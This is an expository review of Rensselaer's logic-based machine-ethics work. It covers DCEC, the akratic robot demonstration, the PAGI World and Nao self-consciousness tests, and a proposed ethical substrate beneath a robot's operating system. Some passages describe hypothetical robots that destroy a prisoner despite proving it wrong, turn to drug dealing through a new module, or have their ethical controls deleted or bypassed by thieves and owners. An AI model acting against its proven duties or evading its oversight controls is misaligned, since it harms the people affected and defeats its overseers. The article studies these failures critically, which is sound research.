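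Answer set programming also has an advantage for the clauses that depend on the absence of a proof. With a finite list of people, actions and moments, and enough time and memory, a solver can always finish its search and establish that a conclusion does *not* follow. ShadowProver cannot guarantee this for F1 and F3b. For a robot choosing between two tracks, that guarantee is probably more useful than the ability to represent what one bystander believes about another's beliefs. DCEC would have a clearer advantage in a case that depends on such beliefs, such as one where P3 stays on the side track because the agent has lied about the trolley, but the group did not simulate such a case in its 2017 paper.

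## What the robots and simulations did

The Rensselaer group used DCEC to control small humanoid robots and characters in a simulator before it simulated trolley problems. Most of this earlier work was part of a US Navy-funded project.

### The Navy project

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research awarded a grant for research on moral competence in robots to Tufts University, Brown University and Rensselaer, with consultants from Georgetown and Yale. The encyclopedia article *Machine ethics* puts the Navy's grants for this kind of research at $7.5 million over five years. Tufts computer scientist Matthias Scheutz led the project, and Paul Bello, the former RAIR Lab student, oversaw it for the Navy. Bertram Malle, who led the psychological side, told Brown University (2014) that once robots interact with people and make more decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical." According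 to Tufts University, the researchers planned to study what makes up human moral competence, model it in robots, and finish with "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically when goals and values conflict.

Rensselaer's part was the logic. RPI's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) describes a robot medic with orders to take urgently needed medication to a field hospital. On the way it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. If it stops, it finds that he may bleed to death unless it applies traction, which would cause him intense pain. Bringsjord argued that such robots need to reason on board, because no finite set of rules written in advance can cover every situation in war. That seems right, but a theorem prover can only work out what existing principles imply for a combination of facts that nobody foresaw. If the robot's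 ethical code has no principle about interrupting a mission to help a stranger, the prover can't supply one.

The slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describe the group's plan for a system with four layers. The bottom layer quickly flags situations that might be ethically important, using methods inspired by the software framework behind IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. The next layer looks for a similar case that the system has already decided. The system uses DCEC* only if that layer reaches no confident conclusion, and after that it uses the version with stronger conditionals. This saves time, but it relaxes the 2006 rule that every action needs a proof. If the bottom layer fails to flag a situation, or the second layer relies on a misleading precedent, no prover checks the action.

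The lab's main demonstrations from this period had the following inputs. The mirror test is older than the grant.

| Demonstration | What the robot sensed | What people supplied | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | the account of the runs mentions no sensors | an order, a past injury and a desire for revenge | two |
| Medical kit | objects in a simulator | duties to injured soldiers | two possible outcomes, no count |
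| Mirror | another agent's movements and a red mark, in simulation | seven axioms | one |
| Pills, simulated | a typed formula | the rules of the game and the fact that the robot had spoken | one |
| Pills, real robots | taps on the head, a spoken question, its own voice | the rules of the game | one, with a video |

### The robot that wanted revenge

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, asked whether a robot could suffer from akrasia, or weakness of will. They held that only conscious persons can have akrasia in its full human form, but that a badly engineered robot could have a purely intellectual version of it. Their example was a military robot that knows it ought not to execute prisoners but does so anyway.

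The robot, Robert, is a Nao, a small humanoid made by Aldebaran, and ShadowProver did its reasoning. In the story, Robert has wanted to destroy "sparkbots", robots that can topple a Nao by driving into it, ever since some of them injured it. Its orders are to detain any it meets. In the first sequence, Robert captures a sparkbot and destroys it, even after proving that it ought not to. In the second, the layered ethical system controls Robert through its operating system, and the prisoner is not harmed.

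The first sequence seems more informative than the second. Robert's prover found the proof that destroying the prisoner was wrong, but this had no effect because nothing in the robot made its actions depend on the proof.

Nobody would build such a robot on purpose, so the group suggested how one might come about by accident. Robert starts out as a rescue robot with a self-defense module, and its handlers later add a module for managing detainees. Each module is harmless when tested alone, but problems occur when both are running.

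The definition of a weak-willed action has eight conditions. In the table, *destroy* stands for "Robert destroys the sparkbot at t₁" and *hold* for "Robert keeps holding it unharmed at t₂". t₃ is a later time, r is Robert, Φ is the condition of its duty, and Γ is everything in the knowledge bases of Robert's modules and operating system. The formulas are slightly simplified.

| | In DCEC* | In words |
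|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(r, now, O(r*, t₂, Φ, hold)) | Robert believes that it ought to hold the prisoner. |
| 2 | D(r, now, destroy) | It desires to destroy the prisoner. |
| 3 | destroy → ¬hold | It can't do both. |
| 4 | K(r, now, destroy → ¬hold) | It knows this. |
| 5 | I(r, t₁, destroy) ∧ ¬I(r, t₁, hold) | The desire overrides the belief about duty. |
| 6 | destroy | It destroys the prisoner. |
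| 7 | Γ with the desire ⊢ destroy; Γ without it ⊬ destroy | It does so because of the desire. |
| 8 | B(r, t₃, O(r*, t₂, Φ, hold)) | Later it believes that it ought to have held the prisoner. |

The formula for condition 5 is much weaker than "overrides", since it requires only that Robert intend one action and not the other. The group gave desires an intensity from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible), but the intensity doesn't appear in the definition. The slides label condition 8 "Regret", but its formula only repeats condition 1 at a later time. Under the 2017 belief rule, beliefs never lapse, so every agent that meets condition 1 automatically counts as regretting what it did.

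Condition 7 can fail if the self-defense module contains a general rule that implies the desire, such as "desire the destruction of whatever has injured you". Taking the desire out of Γ then has no effect, because the rule still implies it. The action remains provable, so Robert doesn't count as weak-willed. An engineer would have to remove everything that implies the desire, and there may be several ways to do that.

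### How a will can be weak in DCEC

Condition 5 seems to contradict rule R14, under which agents intend to do whatever they rightly believe they ought to do.

The definition can be consistent if Robert doesn't believe Φ, because R14 then doesn't apply. But a robot that believes "if this is a prisoner, I ought to hold it" and doesn't realize that it has a prisoner is mistaken about the facts, not weak-willed.

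R14 also doesn't apply if the duty exists only in the agent's opinion. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. DCEC can describe Huck because he has no such duty, but it can't describe Robert in the same way because Robert's duty is real.

The remaining possibility is that Robert's premises contradict one another. Suppose the two modules are consistent together but become inconsistent when the desire for revenge is added. Every formula then follows from Γ with the desire, including those in conditions 1 to 6 and 8. Without the desire, Γ is consistent and need not imply that Robert destroys anything, so condition 7 can hold too. Robert then counts as weak-willed, but the same premises also prove that it spares the prisoner.

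This last reading fits the group's account of modules quite well. "Akratic" then names a design fault that appears when engineers combine software, a useful thing to look for. But the reading doesn't describe an agent that coherently judges one action to be right and does another. If a contradiction is the sign of trouble, engineers could look for contradictions between modules directly, without a theory of the will.

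A milder rule from intention to action would help. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) used one, in which an agent does what it intends unless its action system is busy with something else. Under this rule, Robert could intend to hold the prisoner and still destroy it. The group would have to drop the second half of condition 5, but people with weak wills often keep their good intentions while acting against them. The group would also have to drop the stricter rule from intention to action (R13), which Bello and colleagues still list among the rules of their logic.

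### One medical kit and two soldiers

The medical-kit demonstration took place in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator that the lab built with the Unity game engine. Researchers can write a controller in almost any programming language. The controller exchanges messages with a character called PAGI Guy to push his hands and receive data on what they touch. According to RAIR Lab's *PAGI World*, objects have names, and a controller can look up where an object is in the visual field. This makes perception much easier than it would be for a robot that has to recognize a medical kit in a camera image.

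The case responds to an experiment by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, in which a robot with very simple ethics could save either of two humans but sometimes dithered until it was too late to save either. In RAIR Lab's version, PAGI Guy has a duty to give medical kits to injured soldiers, but finds two injured soldiers and only one kit. It recognizes the dilemma by reasoning in DCEC* and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit in half. It accepts a solution that satisfies its duties well enough, and if it finds none, it forces itself to choose a soldier.

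This is clearly better than helping nobody, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the logic. As with the conflicting norms about a patient's drug, R14 and R13 yield a contradiction here, because the robot has only one kit to give. Something other than these rules has to stop the derivation and break the tie. The 2006 requirements exempted ties and conflicts, so the robot doesn't need a proof that its choice is the right one.

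Someone also has to decide what counts as satisfying a duty "well enough". Half the bandages may be enough for each soldier if both have shallow wounds. But if the kit contains one tourniquet and both soldiers are bleeding heavily, cutting the tourniquet in half could kill them both. A robot that divides the kit therefore needs medical knowledge that the duty to hand out kits doesn't include.

Bello and colleagues used PAGI World for a related case about hackers. A robot intends to help an injured comrade, who is standing near a pit of lava. A virus waits for this intention and then makes the robot attack him. The paper follows the robot through three versions:

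- With no knowledge of which actions are its own, the robot attacks. It also infers that it must have intended the attack, since it saw itself act and knew what the effects would be. It then has incompatible intentions to help and to harm.
- With axioms about self-caused action, the robot notices that it never formed an intention to attack, and shuts itself down.
- With the same axioms and no virus, the robot gives the man the kit.

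This is the only demonstration of the group with something like a control condition, because the first two versions differ in the knowledge the experimenters wanted to test. But it generously assumes that the robot perceives everything that happens, and that the virus takes over the robot's actions but not the monitoring or the off switch, which a competent hacker would probably attack first. The proofs were also still outlines, and Bello and colleagues expected to have a machine check them before the conference.

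### Cogito and the mirror

In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly puts a mark on an animal's face and then shows it a mirror. If the animal reaches for the mark on its own body, it seems to understand that it is looking at itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had built a simulated robot called Cogito that passes a version of this test, and Bringsjord and colleagues reprinted its axioms in their 2015 paper on self-consciousness. The robot reasons roughly as follows:

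1. I waved left, and the other agent waved left at the same time. The same happened when I waved right.
2. An agent that copies me twice is my mirror reflection, so this agent is my reflection.
3. The agent has a red splotch on its head. If my reflection has one, so do I.
4. I don't want a splotch, so I intend to be rid of it.
5. Wiping my forehead removes it, so I intend to wipe my forehead.

People supplied the general statements in lines 2, 3 and 5 as axioms. They also told Cogito that it doesn't want a splotch. In the published fragment of the program, the programmer names the rule for most steps in advance and uses SNARK only to prove that Cogito believes it has a splotch.

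The mirror test is hard for animals mostly because they have to find out how mirrors work, and Cogito is given that knowledge at the start. The axiom about imitation is also false in general. If a child stood opposite Cogito and copied two of its waves, Cogito would *know* that the child was its reflection, even though in DCEC whatever an agent knows is true. Cogito would then wipe its own forehead if it saw a mark on the child's.

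The proof shows that a person can write the reasoning behind the test in DCEC*, including the difference between "that agent has a splotch" and "I myself have one". This was worth showing for a logic meant to handle self-knowledge, but it is little evidence about whether a robot could recognize itself without such axioms.

### "Which pill did you receive?"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder test. Three robots each receive one of five pills. Three of the pills are harmless, and two leave the robot unable to speak. An examiner asks each robot which pill it received and accepts an answer only with a proof. The robot with the harmless pill can't know the answer at first, but if it says "I don't know" and hears itself, it can prove that its pill was harmless.

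Bringsjord and colleagues ran this test in PAGI World and then on three Nao robots. Instead of giving the robots pills, the experimenters tapped sensors on their heads, having secretly muted two of the robots. When asked "Which pill did you receive?", each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill. Each failed and tried to answer "I don't know," but only the unmuted robot made a sound. It heard itself, added this to its knowledge, and tried the proof again. Then it said, "Sorry, I know now!" and explained that it had been able to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill.

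The program translated the spoken question into a formula, with t₂ for the time of the taps and t₄ for the time of the first answer:

K(R3, t₄, ¬happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t₂))

The successful proof goes like this:

1. R3 knows that it said "I don't know" at t₄.
2. It is common knowledge that a robot that takes a dumbing pill can't speak afterward.
3. R3 therefore knows that if it had taken a dumbing pill at t₂, it would not have spoken at t₄.
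4. From lines 1 and 3, R3 knows that it did not take a dumbing pill.

R3 also knows that it received either a dumbing pill or a placebo, so it can conclude that it took a placebo, but the query didn't include that conclusion.

The proof does not depend on the words "I don't know". Under the rules of the game, R3 could have said any other word and proved the same thing. The proof also establishes that R3 knew the answer *at t₄*, which is when it said that it didn't. Its statement was therefore false according to the logic, although it honestly reported a failed search. A second query about a later moment would have avoided this conflict.

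For a theory of self-consciousness, the difficult step comes before line 1, when R3 has to recognize that the voice it hears is its own and not that of an identical robot standing next to it. In PAGI World, the program substituted for hearing by giving R3 the formula in line 1 after R3 displayed its message. The prover didn't restart automatically, so the experimenter typed the same question again. The physical Nao did hear its own voice, but the other two robots were muted, so it had no other robot's voice to confuse with its own. A trial with a second robot able to speak would have tested whether the Nao could tell the difference, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report how many times the robots played the game.

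The press took more interest in the Naos than in anything else the lab had made. Gizmodo called the robot's reply "an example of self-awareness, albeit in very basic form", but added that there was no true self-awareness. The paper's title, *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, can suggest that the robots are self-aware, but its text firmly supports the view that they are not. Bringsjord does not believe that any of these robots is self-conscious, because he thinks that self-consciousness requires conscious experience and that no machine can have it. He calls them "zombies" that engineers can build to pass tests, though he adds that some of his coauthors may disagree.

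Neither the mirror test nor the pill game involves a duty. Even if moral competence requires self-consciousness, as the group argues, passing these tests is only a step toward ethical behavior. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet fully worked out what role self-knowledge plays in moral reasoning.

### Toy cases

All these scenarios are very small, with the robots choosing between a few actions and people telling them in advance which facts matter. The reports include no comparison with another system on the same task and no count of failures, so a reader can't tell how many attempts the Naos needed. Later work followed the same pattern. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) describes two simulations in which an AI decides whether to lock a weapon. In one it must lock out a shooter, and in the other it must let someone kill the shooter to save four law enforcement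 officers. ShadowProver took less than a second to reach the first verdict and three seconds to reach the other, using formulas that people had written for the purpose.

Rensselaer was not unusual in this. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. More than half gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About three in four machines needed someone to prepare their input by hand. The field had no benchmarks, and researchers didn't agree on what the correct output would be. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) still called the 2020 review the only systematic review in machine ethics.

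Tolmeijer and colleagues included three other Rensselaer papers in their survey, from 2005, 2012 and 2017, but not the prisoner, medical-kit or Nao demonstrations. They classed each paper as evaluated by logical proof, which puts the three in the better half of the field. The 2017 paper, on double effect, was also one of the few that came with code. But Tolmeijer and colleagues ask for evidence both that a system's conclusions follow from its premises and that the system behaves as expected in different cases, and the Rensselaer proofs provide only the first.

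Researchers have since raised similar complaints about tests of large language models. According to *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that most rely on prepackaged scenarios that point out the morally relevant features. Such tests can't show whether a system would notice those features by itself. The same limit applies to the demonstrations with Robert and PAGI Guy, whose programmers gave them duties that fit the situation. *Position* (2026) reports that Snoswell and colleagues also found that tests of a model's justifications don't usually check whether the reasoning supports the decision. The Rensselaer approach does better on this point, because when a robot acts on a verdict from its prover, anyone with the premises and the proof can check how it reached that verdict.

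Small scenarios can still be good experiments. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) rebuilt Winfield's experiment on a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk toward it. The researchers gave up realism to keep the number of states finite, so that formal verification could cover every situation the grid allows. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), several kinds of agent drive a rescue vehicle through the same simulated disaster. The utilitarian agent crosses hazards and detours to save an extra victim. The "dutiful" agent avoids the hazards and helps someone else only after securing its commitment to the victim it was sent for. Neither world is more lifelike than PAGI World, but the grid allows exhaustive checking and the rescue task allows comparison. The Rensselaer demonstrations included neither exhaustive checking nor comparison, although the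 lab had designed PAGI World, which it no longer maintains, for comparing rival systems.

### Existence proofs and psychometrics

The group could reply that one success is enough to show that something is possible. If a skeptic claims that no robot can prove which pill it took, one Nao that does so refutes the claim, and a hundred more trials would add little. The lab's demonstrations are good existence proofs that DCEC* can express revenge, scarcity, reflections and silence, and that a prover can reason about all of them.

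The program's main promise is that a robot will *never* act impermissibly, and one good action is weak evidence for a claim about all actions. Robert's restraint in the second sequence shows that a robot with this design can spare a prisoner, but a machine unable to harm anyone would also do so. A single case is more useful for showing that a danger exists. If two modules that had each passed their tests produced a vengeful robot, that would show that testing modules separately is not enough. Robert's failure only illustrates this danger, since the group set out to stage it.

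Bringsjord and colleagues also defend their work more generally through an approach they call psychometric AI. They would rather build machines that pass well-defined tests from psychology and philosophy than argue endlessly about whether machines can really think, and they count each test a robot passes as progress. This approach produces claims that people can check, and it let the group make a specific and modest claim about the Naos in a debate where such claims are rare.

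Human psychometric tests, however, rely on the person taking them not having seen the questions. A vocabulary test uses a small sample of words to estimate how many a child knows, which doesn't work if she has memorized the answers. The programmers of Cogito and the Naos knew the test and wrote axioms for it. A few lines of ordinary code could also pass the pill game by making a robot say it had the placebo whenever its microphone picked up its own voice.

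The group used the same logic and similar provers for several tasks. To show that this generality matters, an examiner could change the task after the programmers had finished and give the robots only the new rule. For example, the examiner could add a pill that silences a robot only after a minute.

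## Placing the ethical check beneath the robot's applications

In the prisoner demonstration, the robot Robert proved that it ought not to destroy its captive, but nothing in its software made its actions depend on the proof. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that engineers must build this dependence into the operating system, the software through which a machine's other programs use its hardware. Ethical controls that run as an ordinary application stop working if somebody deletes them or installs a program that bypasses them.

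The main illustration is a story set in 2084. A company called Illium Health uses robots to nurse terminally ill patients. The robots lost their expensive logic-based ethical controls after a financial collapse. Illium finds that their lack of empathy is shortening patients' lives and hurting profits, so it buys an empathy module called COLT. One robot looks after a historian with leukemia, who has at most three months to live and a six-year-old daughter who will probably end up on the streets. His belongings include a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT's output is that the robot should do the same. A few simple safeguards remain, such as one against firing a loaded gun at a person, but they don't cover drug dealing.

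In a shorter story, terrorists steal a NATO robot with excellent ethical software and delete the software, which ran above the operating system.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose that every robot operating system include an ethical substrate, a layer above the sensors and motors and below all higher-level programs. The substrate must approve each action the robot plans, even if the program behind the action has its own ethical controls. Ideally it also certifies every software change, so that nobody can add, update or delete a module if the result would violate a minimal set of ethical conditions.

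Other researchers have also separated ethical supervision from the rest of a robot's software. Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that can block a robot's actions while it runs. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) adds that such a governor has to be especially robust. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, add a separate ethical layer to an ordinary robot controller. The Rensselaer proposal differs by putting the layer beneath the rest of the robot's software and applying it to software changes as well as actions. *The “big red button” is too late*, a later paper by the group's partners at Tufts, describes an ethical core in a similar place, just above the hardware.

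### Checking modules together

Under the proposal, every module M comes with a description in four parts:

- M_OB: the states that are obligatory according to M.
- M_OP: the states that are optional.
- M_IM: the states that are forbidden.
- KB_M: a knowledge base of what M knows and can do.

The module can work in any way, "even by throwing darts at a wall". Its developers may write the description, or a program may construct it. The robot also has its own knowledge base, KB_Robot.

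In the weaker design, a theorem prover examines one module at a time and looks for a contradiction, written ⊥:

KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ ⊥

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord identify this design with the group's own approach of 2006. The substrate instead pools the descriptions of all the modules, and adds the robot's own obligatory, optional and forbidden states:

KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ∪ KB_N ∪ N_OB ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

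Contradiction is a crude sign of an ethical problem. If one module's knowledge base lists the patient as asleep and another's lists her as awake, the prover finds a contradiction even though nobody has done anything wrong. The same happens if a lighting module lists the night lamp as optional and a nursing module requires it, because "optional" means "neither obligatory nor forbidden".

The check also misses some conflicts between duties. For the weaker design, the chapter gives an alternative formula that tests whether doing something required would make something forbidden obligatory. Suppose a module requires the robot to promise a patient secrecy, the promise would oblige the robot to lie to the doctor, and lying is forbidden. The module fails this version. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the two versions equivalent, but in standard deontic logic (SDL), which they use for illustration,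 the module passes the original check. Its premises are consistent because they are all true if the robot neglects its duty and makes no promise.

### The drug-selling robot

The chapter's worked example simplifies the Illium story. A robot, R, has an information-gathering module called GEN, and COLT adds a duty. In the formulas below, *care* means R takes care of the patient's needs, and *legal* means R earns money lawfully.

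| Source | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| COLT | ○care | R ought to take care of the patient's needs. |
| GEN | poor | The patient needs money. |
| GEN | ¬legal | R has no lawful way to earn any. |
| KB_Robot | (care ∧ poor) → give | Taking care of a patient who needs money means giving him some. |
| KB_Robot | give → have | To give money, R must have it. |
| KB_Robot | have → (sell ∨ legal) | R gets money by selling drugs or lawfully. |
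| KB_Robot | sell → illegal | Selling drugs is illegal. |
| R's prohibitions | ○¬illegal | R ought not to do anything illegal. |

To see where COLT's duty leads, suppose that R fulfills it:

1. care, supposed.
2. poor, from GEN.
3. give, from lines 1 and 2.
4. have, from line 3.
5. sell ∨ legal, from line 4.
6. ¬legal, from GEN.
7. sell, from lines 5 and 6.
8. illegal, from line 7.

R can do what COLT requires only by breaking the law. Checking a single module cannot reveal this, even if engineers add R's prohibition to the check, because the duty is only in COLT's description and the facts about the patient are only in GEN's. The joint check combines the duty, the facts and the prohibition that makes the result objectionable.

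That is how the example should work, but the chapter also lists *care* in KB_Robot as a plain fact. GEN's facts and the robot's own knowledge then lead to line 8 without COLT. The check on GEN misses the problem only because it lacks the ban, so the printed example shows that robots need prohibitions that apply to all modules. The stray fact would have to be deleted for the example to show that modules need to be checked jointly.

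If the hospital installs COLT while all its patients are wealthy, GEN has no record of a patient who needs money, so COLT passes the check. The conflict appears when the first poor patient arrives, perhaps a year later. The substrate therefore has to repeat the check whenever somebody changes the software or the robot learns something relevant.

### Whether SDL yields the contradiction

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the theorem prover SNARK found the inconsistency. The obvious way to derive it is to pass the obligation along the chain from ○care to ○illegal, which contradicts ○¬illegal.

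The chapter correctly states SDL's rule for deriving one obligation from another: if p → q is provable, then so is ○p → ○q. But the rule covers only implications that are provable from logic alone, so it doesn't cover "if R sells drugs, R does something illegal," which is an assumption about the law. Without this restriction, R's duty to take care of the patient would imply, on a rainy day, that it ought to rain, because "if R takes care of the patient, it rains" is true whenever it rains. The chapter's English explanation, that p "causes" q, makes the rule sound much broader than it is.

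No other derivation produces a contradiction either, as a counter-model with two worlds shows. In the actual world, R takes care of a poor patient by selling drugs and breaks the law. In the one ideal world, R takes care of a patient who isn't poor, and nobody breaks the law. All the premises, including the stray fact, are then true in the actual world. In SDL, they describe a robot that fulfills one duty and violates another, so the joint check, applied as defined, would approve COLT. Since SNARK reported an inconsistency, its input must have contained something stronger than SDL. The programmers had to supply the rules for "ought", because SNARK has none of its own.

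One repair is to put the facts and conditionals inside the ought-operator, as Furbach and colleagues did with the ranking in the hospital example. Then ○illegal follows by axiom A2, and A3 yields the contradiction. This requires the premise ○poor, "it ought to be that the patient needs money", which sounds monstrous but is harmless if the ideal worlds are just the best ones still open to the robot, as in Horty's logic. R can't lawfully change the patient's poverty, so the patient is poor in all of those worlds.

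Somebody then has to mark which facts R can't change. If a programmer marks a patient's pain as unchangeable when R could relieve it, the check reports a conflict with R's duty to do so.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat SDL only as a first approximation and would use DCEC or a related calculus in a real substrate. DCEC would detect the conflict in the drug case differently. If R recognizes both duties, DCEC's rules for deriving actions from duties imply both that R takes care of the patient, thereby breaking the law, and that R doesn't break the law. The contradiction comes from the assumption that robots do everything they recognize as their duty.

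The substrate approves a set of modules when there is no proof of a contradiction. A suitable program can always determine whether such a proof exists in SDL, but not in DCEC. Moving to DCEC would therefore give the substrate the same weakness as the double-effect test, in which an unfinished search can count as a pass.

### Repair by the smallest change

If the prover finds a contradiction while somebody is installing a module, the substrate can reject the module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest a repair, in which a program isolates a minimal set of premises that produces the contradiction, then looks for the fewest additions, deletions and other changes that would make them consistent. The robot's software then has to carry the changed formulas back into the modules they came from. Researchers had used similar methods to repair inconsistent databases.

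In the drug example, with the premises under the ought-operator and the stray fact gone, deleting any one of the eight premises restores consistency. The sensible choice is to delete COLT's duty or narrow it to lawful care. Deleting "selling drugs is illegal" is just as small a change, but it leaves R free to sell drugs. Deleting ¬legal would be right only if there were a lawful way to help, such as calling a social worker. Counting changes can't distinguish these repairs, so overseers would have to rank the premises, for example by protecting prohibitions and allowing changes to facts only when the facts are wrong.

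Carrying the change back into a module may be even harder, because a neural network has no line corresponding to COLT's duty that an engineer could delete, as there would be in a file of rules.

### The stack on DIARC

The lab published the code for its SNARK run, and it also had the four-layer reasoning system from the Navy project. It was working with Scheutz's group at Tufts to attach this "ethical stack" to DIARC, the group's robot architecture. DIARC sends information to the stack, and if the bottom layer flags the situation as ethically charged, the stack works out a solution and returns it to DIARC.

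The IBM framework that inspired the bottom layer combines modules using descriptions of how they work and connect. These are the closest thing in the stack to the proposal's four-part descriptions, though the framework's formats are much less expressive than DCEC.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the stack doesn't meet their own requirement. It never applies deliberate ethical reasoning to plans that the bottom layer doesn't flag, and nothing checks changes to the robot's software. They consider the arrangement satisfactory for military robots in the near term, until somebody gives them operating-system-level control of those robots. The lab owned Nao robots but had no such access to healthcare or military robots.

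They compare the situation to speed limiters in cars. Many limiters are easy to disable using instructions from the internet, and the car drives as well as before. Someone would gain far more by removing a military robot's ethical controls.

The group returned to the subject in a 2018 chapter, *Ethical Operating Systems*. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* cites both chapters for the aim of bringing machine ethics down to an "immutable hardware level", a stronger requirement than putting it in the operating system.

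### Modules that misdescribe themselves

The joint check relies on the modules' descriptions. COLT's developers might leave out a duty because they don't know their module has acquired it, or because they want to sell the module.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point to formal results showing that logic can represent any program, but a formula that represents every step of a program doesn't list the program's goals. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 also limits automatic tools, since it shows that no program can determine for every other program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers whether being a moral machine is one of these undecidable properties, and finds that even defining it is difficult. Any action could lead to harm, so a ban on harm needs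 a threshold of likelihood. Without one, a machine couldn't perform even the most basic tasks.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out cautious tools that reject some harmless modules along with the harmful ones. The substrate can also catch a falsely described module later, because the module's commands must pass through the substrate to reach the motors. But by then the command may only be to move a hand twenty centimeters to the left. To block a drug sale, the substrate has to infer that the hand is holding methamphetamine and that the person in front of the robot is a customer.

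### Owners and thieves

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a substrate would make the terrorists' trivial re-engineering "simply not possible". It would stop thieves who only know how to delete an application, but the thieves in the story belong to a well-funded organization and could install a different operating system. Manufacturers can make this harder with a chip that only starts software carrying their digital signature, but someone who owns the robot can replace the chip. Even an intact ethical system does not guarantee ethical behavior, since experiments have shown that a robot built to act ethically can easily be modified to compete with people or behave aggressively.

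The proposal works better against carelessness. Illium's managers didn't want a drug-dealing robot, and a warning at installation would probably have stopped them. But in the story the robots had lost their earlier controls because of the expense, and a substrate costs money too. If a rival manufacturer sold a cheaper robot without a substrate, a company like Illium might buy it. The requirement that *every* robot operating system include one therefore sounds more like a proposed law than a design.

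A substrate that nobody can change would create another problem, because ethical codes contain mistakes and need exceptions. In the group's example, a police department removes a self-driving car's ban on combining very high speed with risky lane changes, so that officers can use the car in chases. Putting the ban in the operating system would prevent this, but police may sometimes have good reason to drive that way. If the manufacturer can grant exceptions, the system's safety depends on who holds the manufacturer's keys.

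### Verifying the substrate

An error in the substrate could affect everything the robot does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore want formal verification, a proof that the substrate's code meets a specification. Their inspiration was seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and devices). According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, researchers completed a proof in 2009 that seL4 functions correctly and have since extended it to binary code and high-level security properties.

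If only the substrate has the right to command the motors, these security properties prevent applications from bypassing it, because the kernel provably never lets a program acquire new rights. However, in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2023 Abstracts* (2023), Matthew Brecknell describes the guarantees for static systems, in which engineers divide the resources among a fixed set of components. A robot whose owner keeps adding modules isn't static. Kernel size is another limit. Heiser (2026) puts seL4 at about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and a typical monolithic kernel at roughly a thousand times the size of a microkernel. Linux, which many robots run, is monolithic.

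Verification can also cover ethical decisions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* adapts an existing method for verifying software agents to check the choices of a governor, which predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and discards the less ethical ones. A prover for DCEC with counterfactuals would be a much larger system to verify.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention that if engineers recast programs as searches for proofs, only the small program that checks the proofs needs conventional verification. This approach suits the 2006 rule, under which every permission comes with a proof. But the joint check looks for the absence of a proof, which leaves a proof checker nothing to check. In SDL, the substrate could instead require a model, like the two worlds in the counter-model above, and a small program could confirm that every premise is true in it. DCEC doesn't allow this,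 because the group removed the semantics of its operators.

In 2015, perhaps the chief obstacle was that very few people were trained to verify software. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praised a program by DARPA, the US defense research agency, that turned parts of the work into games for nonexperts. So far the games had covered writing specifications, which the two researchers called the "easier half". Govindarajulu's dissertation had contributed games for the harder half, in which players find proofs that programs meet their specifications.

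By late 2026, the shortage of experts matters much less because AI systems write long formal proofs, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A small checker such as Lean verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A proof that a substrate's code meets its specification is the same kind of proof, so the work of finding one is no longer a strong reason to leave a substrate unverified.

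Writing the specification is now harder than proving that the code meets it. An AI can prove that the code never approves an action that the formal rules forbid, but people still have to decide what the rules should forbid and whether the formulas express it. The drug example needed only eight short formulas, but the published version contains a stray fact and relies on a step that its logic doesn't allow.

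### Machines that stop people

The group has also proposed machines that restrain humans. RAIR Lab lists an April 5, 2015 opinion piece by Bringsjord in the Times Union, an Albany newspaper, titled "Ethical AI Could Have Thwarted Deadly Crash". Twelve days earlier, the copilot of a Germanwings airliner had deliberately flown it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In 2019 Bringsjord wrote about guns for the same newspaper. In a passage quoted in ExpertFile's *The Gun Control Debate is at a Stalemate*, he suggested that ethical guns could also prevent police from shooting people who don't pose a sufficient threat.

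*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* sets out the reasoning for such a gun. Killing is wrong, on the view it adopts, because it cuts off a person's chance of reaching any future goal. The paper defines "x prevents y from achieving goal g by action a" by four conditions:

- x knows that y desires g and intends to achieve it.
- x knows that y intends to do something that will achieve g unless x blocks it.
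- x knows that doing a will block it.
- x does a.

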